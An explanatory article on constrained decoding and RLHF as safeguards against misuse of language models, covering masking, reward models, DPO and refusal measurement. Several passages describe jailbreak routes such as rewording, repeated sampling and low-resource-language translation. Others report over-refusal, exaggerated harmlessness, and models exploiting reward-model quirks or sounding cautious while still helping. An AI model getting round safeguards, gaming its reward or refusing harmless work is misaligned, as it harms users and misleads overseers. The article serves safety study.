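# Constrained decoding and reinforcement learning from human feedback as safeguards against misuse of language models

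## What are the two safeguards, and whom are they meant to stop?

Companies that build large language models, which are programs that write text, add safeguards to keep that text from helping people commit crimes, build weapons or hurt others. Two of these safeguards act on the probabilities from which a model's next word is chosen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers before the public uses it, so that it is more likely to refuse a harmful request or answer it safely. Constrained decoding limits or changes which pieces of text the model can choose as it writes, without altering the trained model.

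### How a model writes, and where each safeguard acts

A language model handles text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes such models as complex machines for calculating probabilities (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023). The model takes in the user's request and the answer so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, which together make up the next-token distribution. Software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the decoder picks a token that marks the end. The newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, write those steps in the same way.

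The simplest decoder always picks the most probable token. More often, the decoder picks a token at random, in proportion to probabilities that a few settings have adjusted. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. A top-k setting keeps only the k most probable tokens, and a top-p setting keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama 2 model with a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9. These settings are meant to make text readable and varied, not safe, but random selection does affect safety because the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

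RLHF is applied earlier, during training. Developers start from a base model, the model before the safeguard is added, and have people or an AI judge compare its answers. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the judges would prefer. They then adjust the base model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it produces answers the reward model rates highly. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* describes the result as a change in the types of output a model is likely to produce. The trained model computes a different next-token distribution for the same request, without a separate rule running during generation.

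Constrained decoding acts one step later, after the model has computed the distribution and before a token is picked. Its everyday commercial use is to force answers into a data format that other software can read. *Structured outputs*, a guide from the model-hosting company Together AI, explains that at every step, any token that would break the format has its probability set to zero. This is a hard constraint, and a safety rule can work the same way with a different list of what to forbid. A softer form, steering, raises or lowers the probabilities of tokens according to a score for safety or quality.

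An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose someone makes a harmful request, to which a helpful answer would begin with "Sure" and a refusal with "I".

| First token of the answer | Base model | After RLHF | Base model with "Sure" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Any other token | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Training has moved most of the probability to the refusal but has left a little on "Sure". The hard constraint reduces the probability of "Sure" to zero and redistributes it among the remaining tokens. A third of the probability is now on other tokens, some of which may begin the same harmful answer in different words. So the constraint is certain to block the token but does little to control the meaning of the answer. Training does affect the meaning, but without any guarantee about individual tokens.

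Developers rarely rely on either safeguard alone. In 2023, Ji and colleagues listed four groups of techniques: editing the training data, further training on chosen examples, RLHF and the related method Constitutional AI, in which an AI does the judging, and filters on prompts and outputs. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for the research institute GovAI from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, added hidden instructions to the model, monitoring that can lead to a user being banned, and rejection sampling, in which the system writes several answers and shows only the one with the best score. Neither overview listed constrained decoding separately. A later list by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), also includes control over who may use a model and which of its capabilities they can reach. It separates techniques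 that modify a model's parameters from techniques that act around the model. RLHF belongs to the first group and constrained decoding to the second. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training as the first line of defence against misuse but not yet robust enough to prevent all of it, and says that separate detectors that check requests and answers are now standard for the most advanced models. *Second Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, calls this layering "defence-in-depth", meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still hold.

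### Misuse, and three kinds of user

Misuse means that a person seeks a model's help to do harm. It differs from a malfunction, in which a model does harm by accident, such as by giving false medical advice to an ordinary user who asks about a symptom. Bengio and colleagues treat the two as separate goals for safeguards. Their example for misuse is refusal training, and their example for malfunctions is detecting factual errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates malicious use from malfunctions. Some cases, such as self-harm, can fit both categories. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the auditing office of the US Congress, lists help with self-harm as a product of malicious use, but also describes a system that fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm as inadvertently harmful.

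A safeguard's success rate means different things for accidental harm and deliberate misuse. Someone at risk of accidental harm isn't trying to defeat the safeguard, so one that works 99 times in 100 protects them at that rate, but someone bent on misuse can try again after a refusal. Ji and colleagues likewise note that the success of control techniques in general often depends on how dedicated the user is.

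It helps to have three people in mind. The first types a harmful request into a chat window in plain words and gives up when the model refuses. The weights and the decoder are on the provider's computers, and this person doesn't tamper with either.

Another uses the same hosted service but works around refusals by rewording the request, surrounding it with other material or sending it many times. This user cannot change the weights unless the provider lets customers train the model further on their own data. Users who connect through the provider's programming interface (API) can control part of the decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a feature that constrains a model's output to a format the customer supplies, which lets the customer write a hard constraint. Control over the random draw varies by model. Anthropic's migration guide for its Claude 4.5 models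 told customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either the temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

The last of the three has downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, run and alter. This person runs the decoder and sets its rules, so a constraint the developer recommends applies only as long as the user chooses to keep it. The effects of RLHF, by contrast, are in the weights and come with the download, although the user can weaken them by training the model further. Bengio and colleagues note that people can use and modify such models without oversight by the original developer.

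These are situations more than types of people, since someone refused by a hosted service can download an open-weight model the same evening. Both safeguards clearly address the person who simply asks. Whether training a model to refuse does much to prevent deliberate misuse is disputed.

### What the measures count

A refusal here means a response that declines the request and gives no substantive part of what the user wanted, as in the grading instructions of *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). Under those instructions, a warning followed by an answer is not a refusal, and neither is a response that declines but then supplies useful content. Garbled text counts only if it clearly declines.

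Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. The standard example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) treats such errors as a frequent side effect of safety training. Researchers do not all define over-refusal the same way. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) includes partial refusals of safe prompts in its over-refusal rate, so it can count a half-answer that would not be a refusal under the stricter instructions above.

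A refusal rate on harmful requests means little unless one also knows how many harmless requests the model answers, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. The 450 prompts on Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page therefore mix harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar questions that are unsafe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) applied the same check to 72 models, giving each a set of harmless instructions to match the harmful ones. Across all 72, complying with fewer harmful instructions was not correlated with refusing more harmless ones, which suggests that the safer models were not just refusing everything. Within some model families, however, the more cautious versions did refuse more harmless instructions.

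Even an accurate refusal rate may not show which safeguard was responsible. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three places where a hosted service can turn a request down: a detector that stops the request before or while the model writes its answer, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that tend to draw refusals, the detector blocked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The detector therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of what looks like the model's over-refusal, so it would be a serious mistake to attribute the whole figure to the model's training.

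A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak works for many. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Success is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the blocked help, as judged by the test's own grader. The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), plain harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had an average attack success rate of 2.7%, but the model explicitly refused only 46.0% of them. Different graders produced the two figures, and neither figure shows what the remaining responses, about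 half of the total, contained.

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how responses are graded than on the attack itself. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, put them to three open-weight models and scored the responses in several ways. A keyword check, which counts any response without certain stock refusal phrases as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model used to grade whether responses were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or providing any help.

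A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a case where attacks actually succeed half the time against both models and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly missed successes on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%. The researchers also found that some supposedly harmful test requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

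Many studies report the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked, which rises with the number of attempts even if the attack itself is no better. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 1% per try, that is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which earlier researchers reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but allowed the first 392 responses per request and the second only one.

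Repeating a harmful request can work without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in their original wording and at an ordinary temperature. Half of the requests got at least one response that the stricter grader counted as successful. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the sample is small, so the 50% rate should not be assumed to hold for current models.

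## How can a decoder forbid particular outputs?

A decoder can forbid a word with a hard constraint, which removes the word from the available choices. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the constraint's guarantee concerns what the decoder can produce, regardless of the probabilities the model assigns. Simply telling the model not to use a word often fails. In an example from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a user asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris", and models frequently answer "Paris" anyway. The instruction makes the word less likely, but the question makes it more likely.

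### From a rule to a mask

A rule can be a list of banned words, a pattern such as "sixteen digits in a row", or a grammar that describes a data format or programming language. Before the answer begins, software compiles the rule into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads text. The current state records all the information about the text so far that is needed to apply the rule. An automaton that bans the string "cat" needs four states: no match yet, "c" just read, "ca" just read, and "cat", which is forbidden. Grammars with nested brackets need a parser that also keeps track of which brackets are open, because a fixed number of states can't track nesting of unlimited depth.

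At each step, the software checks whether each token in the model's vocabulary would complete something forbidden or lead to a point from which no permitted text can follow. It records the results in a mask, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes as a list with a 1 for each allowed token and a 0 for each forbidden one. The decoder sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and picks a token. The automaton then moves to its next state.

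Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the rule forbids the first. The other three add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second token is still twice as likely as the third. In practice, the decoder instead changes the raw scores from which it calculates probabilities. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines the operation as adding minus infinity to each forbidden token's score, which has the same effect.

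Masking adds little time. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write function calls, the short commands a model uses to operate other software. Ordinary masking slowed the model by 8%.

However, the mask did not always produce a valid call. It only checked that a valid ending existed at some length, so the model could keep adding text until it reached the length limit. About 1% to 5% of outputs broke the format this way. When Dang and colleagues changed the mask to check that the answer could still end within the remaining space, every output was valid, and the slowdown was 10%.

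### Why a ban is harder than a format

A required format limits which tokens can come next. If an answer must consist of `{"x":`, a whole number and a closing brace, the decoder has very few tokens to choose from at any point. A ban permits almost everything, but the forbidden phrase can begin at any character, so the software has to check for it throughout the answer.

The phrase also might not match the model's token boundaries. The model might write "cat" as one token, as "c" and "at", or across the end of one token and the start of another, so removing the single token for "cat" would leave the other ways of writing it available. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) notes that providers often let customers submit lists of banned tokens. Such a list has this weakness unless it covers every way of splitting the word. Google's *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*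 identifies the mismatch between tokens and formal rules as the main complication and uses automata to resolve it.

Word boundaries cause a further problem. A ban on the string "cat" also blocks "category" and "concatenate". If the rule bans only the whole word, the decoder can't reject "cat" as soon as it appears, because the word may be incomplete. It has to forbid the space or full stop that would complete the word, which can push an answer about cats towards "category". The alternative is to let the model finish the word, then delete it and try again.

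Long word lists are manageable because the number of states grows no faster than the total number of letters in the list. Patterns with gaps can require many more states. For example, to forbid an "a" followed exactly ten characters later by a "b", the automaton has to track which of the last ten characters were "a", which has 1,024 possibilities. Each extra character in the gap doubles that number. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) states the general result that a deterministic automaton, which is in only one state at a time, may need exponentially many states, while a nondeterministic one, which can be in several at once, needs a number proportional to the length of the pattern. Dang and colleagues had this problem with a grammar for SQL, a language for querying databases. Their nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, and the computer ran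 out of memory building the deterministic one.

One advantage of bans over formats is that reaching the length limit can't break them. Half of a data record is useless to the software that reads it, but if an answer doesn't contain a forbidden phrase, cutting it off early won't introduce one.

### How masking distorts the answer

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step, but not those of whole permitted answers. Suppose a model starts with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. Without masking, it would reach a permitted ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

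| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a permitted ending after it | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of both | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Share of permitted answers, if one discards the rest | 9% | 91% |
| Share of answers under stepwise masking | 90% | 10% |

The fourth row shows correct conditioning. Out of 1,000 unconstrained answers, 99 would be permitted, 9 starting with A and 90 with B. Stepwise masking allows A 90% of the time because A has a permitted ending, however unlikely. The mask takes effect only after A, when it forces an ending that the model would otherwise produce 1% of the time.

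This matters for safety if A is the start of a harmful answer and B the start of a refusal. Discarding forbidden answers and starting again would mostly produce refusals, whereas masking would mostly produce the harmful answer with its forbidden words replaced.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the distortion on the language model Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they prompted it for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. The success rate fell to 30%, because whenever the model started with 0, the mask forced it to complete 00000.

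The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would complete a permitted answer after picking that token. In the example above, this means multiplying 0.9 by 0.01 and 0.1 by 0.9. No one can calculate that chance exactly for a large model and a general rule, because it depends on every possible continuation. Discarding forbidden answers and retrying gives the right proportions without the calculation, but takes about ten attempts per answer in the example. It would take far fewer attempts for a ban that ordinary answers seldom break, though the user could see nothing until the whole answer had passed the check.

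Several methods estimate the missing factor. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, generates many answers and records how much probability each opening loses to dead ends, so that later answers avoid them. It eventually reaches the correct distribution, but this can be slow. On one programming task, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, 69 were correct, compared with 363 for masking, because masking happened to favour the most likely answer.

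In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model before generation to predict, from the parser's current state and the next token, whether an output would end up valid. They trained it on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. On a set of 14 grammars, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, compared with up to 20 times as long for ASAp, which needed about 84 minutes to produce one sample from a full SQL grammar.

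To correct the distortion, Dang and colleagues instead keep several partial answers and favour the more promising ones, using a simpler statistical model of the language model to estimate which those are. With 16 partial answers, this raised the accuracy of function calls only from 69.7% to 71.5%, and the statistical model made each token take about three times as long as in unconstrained generation.

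Most of these tests concern code and data formats, but *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2025) tested a repair on offensive language. The model first writes a sentence freely. The method then uses the probabilities of alternatives for each token to build a simplified distribution around that sentence, which can be conditioned exactly on the rule. It draws permitted sentences from this distribution and chooses among them according to their probability under the language model.

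The rule forbade a list of swear words, slurs and other profanity. Llama 3 8B continued prompts that were the beginnings of texts, and an automated scorer judged how toxic the continuations were. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of several continuations was toxic.

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 38.3% | 7.6% |
| Stepwise word ban | 32.4% | 6.9% |
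| Locally constrained resampling | 28.0% | 6.4% |

The text remained about as fluent, judging by how well a larger model could predict it. On toxic prompts, the repair reduced toxicity nearly twice as much as the plain ban. The ban blocked every word on the list, yet more than a quarter of those prompts still produced text that the scorer rated toxic. The experiment also measures rude continuations by a fairly small model, so it provides little evidence about people seeking help with a crime.

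### What word lists miss

In machine translation, users may want to keep a particular term out of the result, but a model can produce the banned word in another grammatical form. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, 2023) proposed training the translation model with word stems as the constraints, so that one entry would cover every form. This helped to some extent, but the problem often persisted.

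*Don't Say It!* (2026) studied language models playing Taboo, a game in which a player describes something without using certain words. One version of the constraint banned every token that could begin a forbidden stem, as well as longer tokens that started with such a stem. The models then had to use synonyms and roundabout descriptions, and the ban sometimes blocked harmless words that shared a root with a forbidden one. A second version checked the stem only after the model had completed a word, so the check applied to the whole word instead of a fragment.

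Banning words fails as a safeguard because a model that can describe a banana without naming it, as players do in Taboo, can presumably do the same for a poison. A longer list leaves the model fewer words to work around the ban but also blocks more harmless ones, and a chemist or a nurse may have good reason to name the poison.

### Constrained decoding for secure code

Computer code looks like a better candidate because some security flaws are visible in a program's text. In 2024, researchers introduced CodeGuard+, a set of 91 programming prompts, and a method called constrained beam sampling, which develops several partial programs at once and makes them follow security rules. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives examples of these rules. One required replacing the function sprintf with the safer snprintf, which limits how much text a program writes into memory. Another required a check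 that a position in a list was within bounds. With such rules, freely available models could write code that was both secure and correct more often than GPT-4 did without them.

Later results were less favourable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that the method cut the share of tasks that Llama 3 8B solved on its first attempt from 82.2% to 72.2%. An independent re-evaluation in 2026 found that the security gains on another model, Mistral, were small or negative. It also found that most outputs from two models had faulty indentation and needed repair with a script before testing. The original study had not measured this defect, which can stop a Python program from running.

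The more basic problem is that the researchers wrote separate rules for each prompt, knowing which flaw it was likely to produce. The review concludes that these rules do not transfer to new tasks. A programmer who knew which flaw to expect would need the safeguard much less, so the 2024 result is better read as evidence of what constraints can do with expert guidance than as a forecast of how well they would work in everyday use.

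Researchers have since tried to replace the handwritten rules. Some run a small security model alongside the main one, and others steer with signals from inside the main model. According to the review, CodeLlama's correctness fell from 68.1% to 65.7% with one steering method, SCS-Code, while correctness improved by an average of 7.5% with another, DuoSteer.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. When the analyser raises an alert, the system has the model rewrite the code from an earlier point. This worked only under certain conditions, and worked best when a small local change could fix the flaw. Such analysers miss most errors in a program's logic or in how it checks users' identities. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) argues that any protection tied to the decoder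 adds overhead each time someone uses the model. It changes the model's weights instead.

All of this work protects honest programmers from accidental flaws. It would not stop a model from writing malware for someone who asks, and it might make that malware less buggy.

### Which harms fit a rule

Hard constraints work best when another program will read the text. If a model may read files but not delete them, the decoder can leave the delete command out of the permitted function names. The model cannot paraphrase the command, because the receiving software responds only to the exact name. The same holds for a ban on sprintf. But a permitted function can still serve a harmful purpose, as when a model uses an ordinary email tool to send a fraudulent message. A badly chosen format can also leave the model no way to write a refusal.

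Blocking is less certain to help with private identifiers than with slurs. A slur itself does much of the harm, so removing it helps even if the insult survives in other language. For private identifiers, a decoder can use a pattern to block anything shaped like a payment card number, or a list to block a particular person's phone number if the operator is willing to store it there. Both help against accidental leaks, but a user who wants the number can ask for it in words or with a letter between the digits. The card pattern will also block some harmless order numbers.

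Rules can constrain the meaning of a text as well as its form when meaning has an exact definition. *ChopChop* (2025) does this for programs by checking whether a partial program can still become one with the required property. The guarantee depends on the check being correct. Researchers can sometimes prove this for a check on programs, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a paragraph of ordinary English would help someone make a poison. Software can only estimate that, which is what steering by a learned score does.

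Some harms also depend on facts that are not in the answer. A locksmith and a burglar may need the same explanation of how a particular lock opens, and a rule based only on the text must either allow it for both or refuse it to both.

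## How does training on human preferences teach a model to refuse?

Human judges can often tell whether an answer would help someone do harm, and RLHF trains the model on thousands of their judgements. The method itself does not define harm. It trains the model to produce more of whatever the judges prefer, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests only if the judges prefer refusals.

### From example answers to a reward model

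RLHF starts with a model already trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This model might respond to a question with more questions. The first step is therefore usually supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. If the examples include refusals of harmful requests, the model begins to imitate those refusals.

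OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and well-documented case. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, then the company's large model, on example answers to about 13,000 prompts.

The next step uses comparisons, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so about 33,000 prompts yielded many more comparisons.

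Developers then turn a copy of the fine-tuned model into a reward model. They replace its final layer, so that it gives each answer a single score instead of computing a probability for every possible next token. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into a predicted preference:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so a score of 5 means nothing on its own. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer A, a gap of 1 in A's favor means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 4 means 98%.

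During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice people made. Suppose people preferred a refusal over a set of harmful instructions. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scored the refusal 2 points higher than the instructions, and 2.13 if it scored the refusal 2 points lower. Training therefore mostly corrects the scores of pairs that the reward model put in the wrong order.

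Human preference judgements are inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors who had supplied the training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between researchers at Anthropic and the crowdworkers who supplied their data.

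Reward models can also score an answer too highly because it is well written. In one test by Bai and colleagues, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The reward model scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

### Optimising for the reward

In the last step, the model answers a large set of prompts and the reward model scores each finished answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the model sometimes refuses a harmful request and sometimes complies, and the refusals score higher, training makes refusals more common.

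A model uses the same weights to answer every request, so changing them in training also affects its answers to requests that were not in the training set. As a result, the model can refuse harmful requests that nobody anticipated, but it can also refuse harmless ones that sound similar.

Pursuing the score without limit is risky, because the model may find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the base model, here the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Training tries to maximise

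average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution differs from the base model's. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model, taken over answers the trained model writes. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

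An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. The base model refuses a certain harmful request 20% of the time and complies the other 80%. Refusals earn a reward of 2, compliance earns 0, and β is 0.5.

| Refusal rate after training | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| 93% | 1.86 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
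| 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.20 |

The best refusal rate is about 93%, because a higher rate would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward. With β at 1, the best rate would be only 65%. With β at 0.1, an ideally trained model would comply about once in 120 million attempts. The compliance rate never reaches exactly zero, because the ideal model gives some probability to every answer the base model could have written.

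Some developers have made the penalty very small. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 per unit of divergence, which typically came to less than 0.1 in total, and thought it might be unnecessary. They also tested how far the reward could be trusted. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a language model to score well on the first, and checked its answers with the second. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit quirks of the first.

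Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) argue in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* that reward models can give credit for tone, formality or length instead of what people valued, and that a KL penalty does not always prevent this. A model trained to refuse could therefore learn to sound cautious while still giving harmful help.

### Training directly on the comparisons

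PPO takes a lot of compute and is difficult to tune. Developers must run several models at once, including the one being trained, the base model and the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO rests on a mathematical fact about the objective above. Once a model has reached the best possible balance of reward and divergence, one can work backwards from its probabilities to the rewards. The reward for an answer equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the base model, plus a term that depends only on the request. When two answers respond to the same request, that extra term is the same for both and cancels out. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

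P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log ratio(A) − log ratio(B)))

where ratio(A) is the trained model's probability of answer A divided by the base model's. Every quantity in the formula comes from the two language models, so developers can adjust the trained model until its implied preferences match the human ones.

Suppose people preferred a refusal to a harmful answer, and β is 0.5. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the implied preference is 50%. If training makes the refusal four times as likely and the harmful answer a quarter as likely, the implied preference for the refusal rises to 80%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, but updates are given less weight as the model gets the pair right. In this example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

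In tests by the researchers who introduced DPO, it did at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that DPO makes training simpler and more stable. However, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If the model starts giving a new kind of bad answer during training, nobody has judged that answer, so developers must collect new comparisons to correct it.

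### What the early models learned

InstructGPT showed how well RLHF could train a model to follow instructions. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The safety results were much weaker. When a prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it had no advantage, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that in most cases the model followed instructions even if this could lead to real harm. They had asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when judging training answers, and the model learned that priority, which made it more likely than GPT-3 to obey someone intent on misuse.

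Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Their core dataset had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and marked the worse answer in each pair. People found it far easier to draw harmful answers from a model trained only for helpfulness than from one trained on both sets.

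The two goals conflicted, however. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance (about 50%) on the other, because the two sets often rank the same answers in opposite orders. For example, a detailed plan for a bank robbery is both the most helpful and the most harmful response to someone who asks for one.

Putting both goals into one reward also produced a model that favoured harmlessness over helpfulness. In an early version of the project, models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, because a short refusal earns a very good harmlessness score and a model only has to recognise a harmful request to produce one at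 the right time.

The data made this worse. Crowdworkers had marked which answer was more harmful, so the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. The problem was also smaller in larger reward models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its original weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model and only 1.5% for their largest, which had 52 billion parameters.

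OpenAI reported a much larger safety gain in 2023: GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This is a relative reduction, so it does not show how often GPT-4 still responded. Falls from 50% to 9% and from 5% to 0.9% are both reductions of 82%. The two models also differed in more than their safety training, so RLHF may not account for the whole improvement.

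### Separate scores for help and harm

One way to address the conflict is to avoid using a single reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of answers separately for each goal. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a well-organised answer. A crowdworker can mark the second as more helpful and the first as less harmful without deciding whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more.

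One method trains a reward model on helpfulness rankings and a cost model on harmlessness data. The cost is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. The language model is then trained to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

To enforce the limit, the method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. During training, λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Their combined scores are 3 − 2λ and λ, so the refusal scores higher once λ is above 1. Developers choose how much harm to tolerate by setting the limit, and the algorithm finds the λ that keeps the average cost within it.

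Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After the first round, they added new prompts from researchers' successful attacks. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original.

The researchers wanted every answer to stay under the cost limit, but reinforcement learning cannot easily ensure that, so they limited the average instead. This means very safe answers can offset a dangerous one. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the model meets a limit of zero.

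Later methods changed parts of this design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with a form of DPO. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two algorithms of this type converge on the best solution without a fitted reward model, even for conversations of no fixed length.

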